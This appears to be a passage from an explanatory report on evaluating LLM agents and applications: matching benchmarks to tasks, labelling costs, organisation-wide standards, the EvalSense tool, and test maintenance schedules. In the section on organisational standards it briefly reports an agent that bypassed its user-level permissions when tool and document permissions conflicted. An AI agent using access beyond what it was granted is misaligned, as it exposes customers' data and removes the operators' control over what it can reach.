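For a coding agent that handles a wide variety of tasks, hamel.dev recommends starting with public benchmarks, as one would when choosing a model. For an agent with a narrow workflow, it recommends product evaluations.

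The difference comes from how well the benchmark's tasks match the agent's work. A benchmark score averages results over many kinds of task, so it is informative about an agent that will do a similar range of work. But suppose the shop wants an agent only to move old checkout pages to a new template. If two of 100 benchmark tasks resemble this, an agent could fail both and still score 80% or more.

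A narrow agent can still reuse an existing grading method, but there is no public set of relevant tasks to test it on. Pan and colleagues describe one agent that rewrites code for new versions of Spark, a system for processing large datasets, and another that optimises database queries. Both teams could check results quickly by compiling the code and running tests, which the researchers say was rare among the agents they studied.

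A company with well-tested code can create such tasks with little work. According to hamel.dev, the team behind the coding assistant Copilot deleted the bodies of functions in existing projects, had the model rewrite them, and ran the projects' own tests. The shop could similarly take 50 checkout pages that its engineers have already converted, restore the old versions, and check whether the agent's conversions pass the same tests.

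Even a general agent needs some evaluations of its own, because code can pass every test and still be bloated or hard to maintain. Anthropic added evaluations of concision and file edits for its coding agent, Claude Code, and later added one for over-engineering.

### Hours, labels and money

The usual figures for planning the work come from practitioners' experience, not from experiments:

| Work | Amount | Guidance from |
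|---|---|---|
| First set of tasks for an agent | 20 to 50 | Anthropic |
| Traces to review at the start | About 100 | hamel.dev |
| Labels for each judged failure mode | 100 to 200 | hamel.dev |
| Examples in a set to rerun after changes | Often 100 or more | hamel.dev |
| Development time for error analysis and evaluation | 60% to 80% | hamel.dev |

Anthropic's reason for the small first set is that early changes to an agent tend to have large effects. With 50 tasks and an expected score of 80%, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points, so a team could detect a jump from 50% to 80% but not one from 80% to 83%.

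The 60% to 80% figure comes from projects that Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar worked on. Those projects may have needed more evaluation than most, since people who hire evaluation specialists often already have a quality problem. The figure also includes reading traces and diagnosing failures, which many teams would call debugging, so adding it to a team's normal schedule would count some work twice.

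The biggest avoidable cost is labelling for judges. Suppose the shop finds six failure modes that all need a judge:

6 × 100 = 600 labels

6 × 200 = 1,200 labels

At two minutes per label, the returns specialist would spend 20 to 40 hours labeling. The specialist could give six verdicts on each conversation, so 100 to 200 conversations might supply all the labels, but only if every failure were common. hamel.dev recommends 30 to 50 failing examples in both the development set and the test set, or 60 to 100 for each failure mode. If a failure occurs in 3% of conversations, someone would have to read about 2,000 random conversations to find 60 examples. The shop would instead have to search for likely failures or create some deliberately.

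If code can check all six failure modes, the shop doesn't need expert labels, because each rule determines the right verdict. It needs only a few cases on each side of each rule to confirm that the code works, which comes to 36 cases with three on each side. Whenever the shop can replace a judge with a code check, as it did for late handovers, it saves 100 to 200 labels.

The 36 cases show only that the checks work, so the shop still needs enough runs to estimate how often its assistant fails. It may also need simulated tools, which can take longer to build than the checks.

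Labels cost far more in some fields. *Metric Match* (2026) cites a rate of up to $500 an hour for oncologists, and some labelling tasks take several hours. At $500 an hour and one hour per label, the labels for six judged failure modes would cost $300,000 to $600,000. That gives a team good reason to redesign its product so that experts can check smaller pieces. For example, hamel.dev suggests that a tool for writing medical reports could first show the doctor each extracted fact with a link to its source, then use the doctor's corrections as labels.

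### Extending known techniques or starting from scratch

Anthropic tells teams that build agents, "You don't need to invent an evaluation from scratch." In its guide, it describes proven techniques for each common type of agent and advises teams to extend them to their own field. By contrast, Husain and Shankar, on hamel.dev, say teams should expect to build most of their evaluators from scratch, because ready-made scores rarely capture what matters in a given application.

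Much of this disagreement disappears once we separate techniques from criteria. Anthropic's sample evaluation for a refund agent combines a check of the final records, a list of required tool calls, a limit of ten turns and a judge that looks for empathy. The shop could borrow this combination, but it would have to replace the refund limit, decide whether ten turns is reasonable and find out whether a lack of empathy is a real problem. In doing so, it would write most of what hamel.dev calls an evaluator.

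The interviews by Pan and colleagues support both views. Of the 20 teams, 15 had no set of tasks with expected results and relied on methods such as user feedback and A/B testing, which compares two versions on real users. The other five built their own sets, one from scratch with expert labels and four from existing material such as logs and support tickets. Pan and colleagues say these sets can't easily be reused elsewhere, which supports hamel.dev's view. But teams in HR, infrastructure and data analysis followed nearly the same procedure. They wrote questions with known answers, collected real interactions, and expanded the set with expert review. This supports Anthropic's claim that techniques transfer.

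According to *AlphaEval* (2026), the tasks themselves don't transfer because real work comes with unstated constraints that outsiders can't see, and because experts judge it by several standards at once. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) cites earlier research in which some practitioners called standard benchmarks "useless" for their own contexts. That is too strong for choosing a model or a general coding agent, but about right for testing a refund policy.

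The two guides still disagree about where to begin, as they do about eval-driven development, and the same compromise works here. The shop should use known techniques for the risks it can foresee, such as refunds without an identity check, and use its traces to decide which judges to build.

### What an organisation can standardise

Suppose the shop belongs to a group with ten LLM applications. hamel.dev recommends standardising how teams sample traces, analyse errors and validate judges, and strongly advises against scoring all ten on the same helpfulness and coherence metrics. The group can also share storage for results and support for labelling, while each team develops its own metrics.

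After trying several arrangements, Anthropic found it most effective to have a dedicated team own the core infrastructure while product teams and domain experts write most of the tasks and run the evaluations. A returns specialist can then decide what counts as a good refund conversation without having to maintain the software.

The group can also require the same kinds of evidence from every team. Commey proposes a minimum set in three tiers:

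| Tier | What the team keeps | What shows that the tests work |
|---|---|---|
| Every application | Test examples, prompt and model versions, automated checks, a sample that people have reviewed | Pass rates with confidence intervals, a human audit of the metrics |
| RAG systems, in addition | Correct source for each question, search logs, citation checks, unanswerable questions | Recall@k or mean reciprocal rank, an audit of whether sources support the answers |
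| Agents, in addition | Traces, tool logs, results from a test environment, approval records | Success rate for each tool, review of traces, replays of failures |

With these records, an auditor could examine a refund agent and an HR assistant in the same way, although the two share no test cases. Commey proposes the tiers as a standard but doesn't test whether teams that follow them build better products.

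Some policies apply across the whole organisation, so teams can share the tests for them. If every application uses the same rule about who may see customers' addresses, the group can write the test accounts and forbidden requests once, though each team would still have to connect them to its own tools. One team that Pan and colleagues interviewed gave its agent the same permissions as its user, but the agent could bypass them when the permissions on tools and documents conflicted.

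Pass rates, like faithfulness scores, are comparable only if the test data and grading match. The group could therefore compare the pass rates of its web and phone assistants on the same 100 refund cases, but not those of its refund agent and HR assistant.

A manager can still compare some facts across all ten applications, such as cost per task (if everyone counts costs the same way), the date each judge was last validated, and the share of policy rules that have a test. Comparing each application with its own past is also reasonable. Rudd and colleagues suggest running the evaluation about ten times on fixed inputs to measure normal variation, then checking whether a later change falls outside that range.

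### How EvalSense helps a team choose

EvalSense, the NHS England tool that Dejl and Pearson describe, standardises part of the choice of metrics. A user enters the task, its risks and its requirements, and an interactive guide suggests evaluation methods. The guide then reports any risks or requirements that the user's selection doesn't cover. The tool can also test the chosen methods on deliberately damaged versions of the user's data.

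The study of clinical notes shows why that last step matters. Dejl and Pearson applied 13 versions of five evaluation methods to notes from six models, and no model came first on all 13. Llama 3.1 8B scored best on two versions of ROUGE, including ROUGE-2, so a hospital that chose its model by ROUGE-2 would have picked it. But the judge that did best on the damaged notes ranked it last, and ROUGE-2 had a correlation of only 0.05 with the amount of damage.

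The guide can check coverage only for risks the user enters. If the shop hasn't discovered that customers dislike late handovers, a complete coverage report won't reveal that problem. All five methods in the study grade text. EvalSense accepts custom evaluators, but the shop would have to write the one that checks the refund records.

### When to rerun, replace or retire a test

Tests need maintenance even if nobody changes the application's code. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends automatically running a fixed set of important test cases whenever a team changes the model, the prompts, the search ranking or a large part of the documents. The team checks the output for new factual errors, weaker refusals and leaks of sensitive data, but doesn't require it to match the old text.

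When the shop changes a policy, it has to update its evaluation before rerunning it. For example, if it shortens its return period from 30 days to 14, it has to update the expected results in its code checks and the labels for its judges.

A fixed set also misses new kinds of failure. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) adds cases from three sources: real use inside the company, failures that led a team to hold back or reverse a release, and deliberately hostile prompts. It warns that old tests may not cover new behaviour, and that tests written to match known good replies may hide real faults. The shop could keep a small fixed set to compare versions over time and a second set that grows.

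To find new cases, hamel.dev suggests reviewing at least 100 fresh traces every two to four weeks, plus 10 to 20 unusual ones each week. A mature product may need only a monthly review unless its use changes.

Test sets grow, and so does the cost of running them. hamel.dev advises teams to weigh that cost against how much they still learn and how serious the failure would be. For the shop, this might give the following schedule:

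| Test | Current result | Cost of a missed failure | Schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code check for the $100 limit | All pass | High | Every change |
| Judge for promises outside the policy | Some fail | Medium | Nightly |
| Judge for leaks of other customers' data | All pass | High | Before each release, with harder cases added |
| Judge for a minor formatting preference | All pass | Low | Retire, or replace with code |

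Anthropic moves tasks that an agent has mastered into a regression set, which runs continuously to catch any decline. This is compatible with dropping some tests that always pass, because a passing test still has value if the failure could return, but that value may be less than the cost of running it.

Commey estimates that a judge costs roughly $10 to $50 per 1,000 replies graded. At the upper figure, grading 100 test conversations a night costs $5, or about $1,800 a year. If the judge catches one $1,000 mistake every two years, it saves only $500 a year. Running it weekly would cost about $260 a year, but a new fault could go unnoticed for up to a week. A code check on the same conversations costs almost nothing, so the shop can keep running it indefinitely.

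Tests that have become too easy can also hide improvements. Anthropic reports that Qodo, a code-review company, was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because Qodo's short coding tests didn't capture the model's gains on longer tasks. Qodo then built a harder evaluation, which showed those gains much more clearly.

Before retiring a test that always passes, the shop should run it on a known failure, such as a reply that promises money by Friday. If that reply passes too, the shop needs to fix the test. Customer complaints are another warning sign. Rudd and colleagues treat high scores alongside low user satisfaction as evidence that the test data doesn't represent real use.
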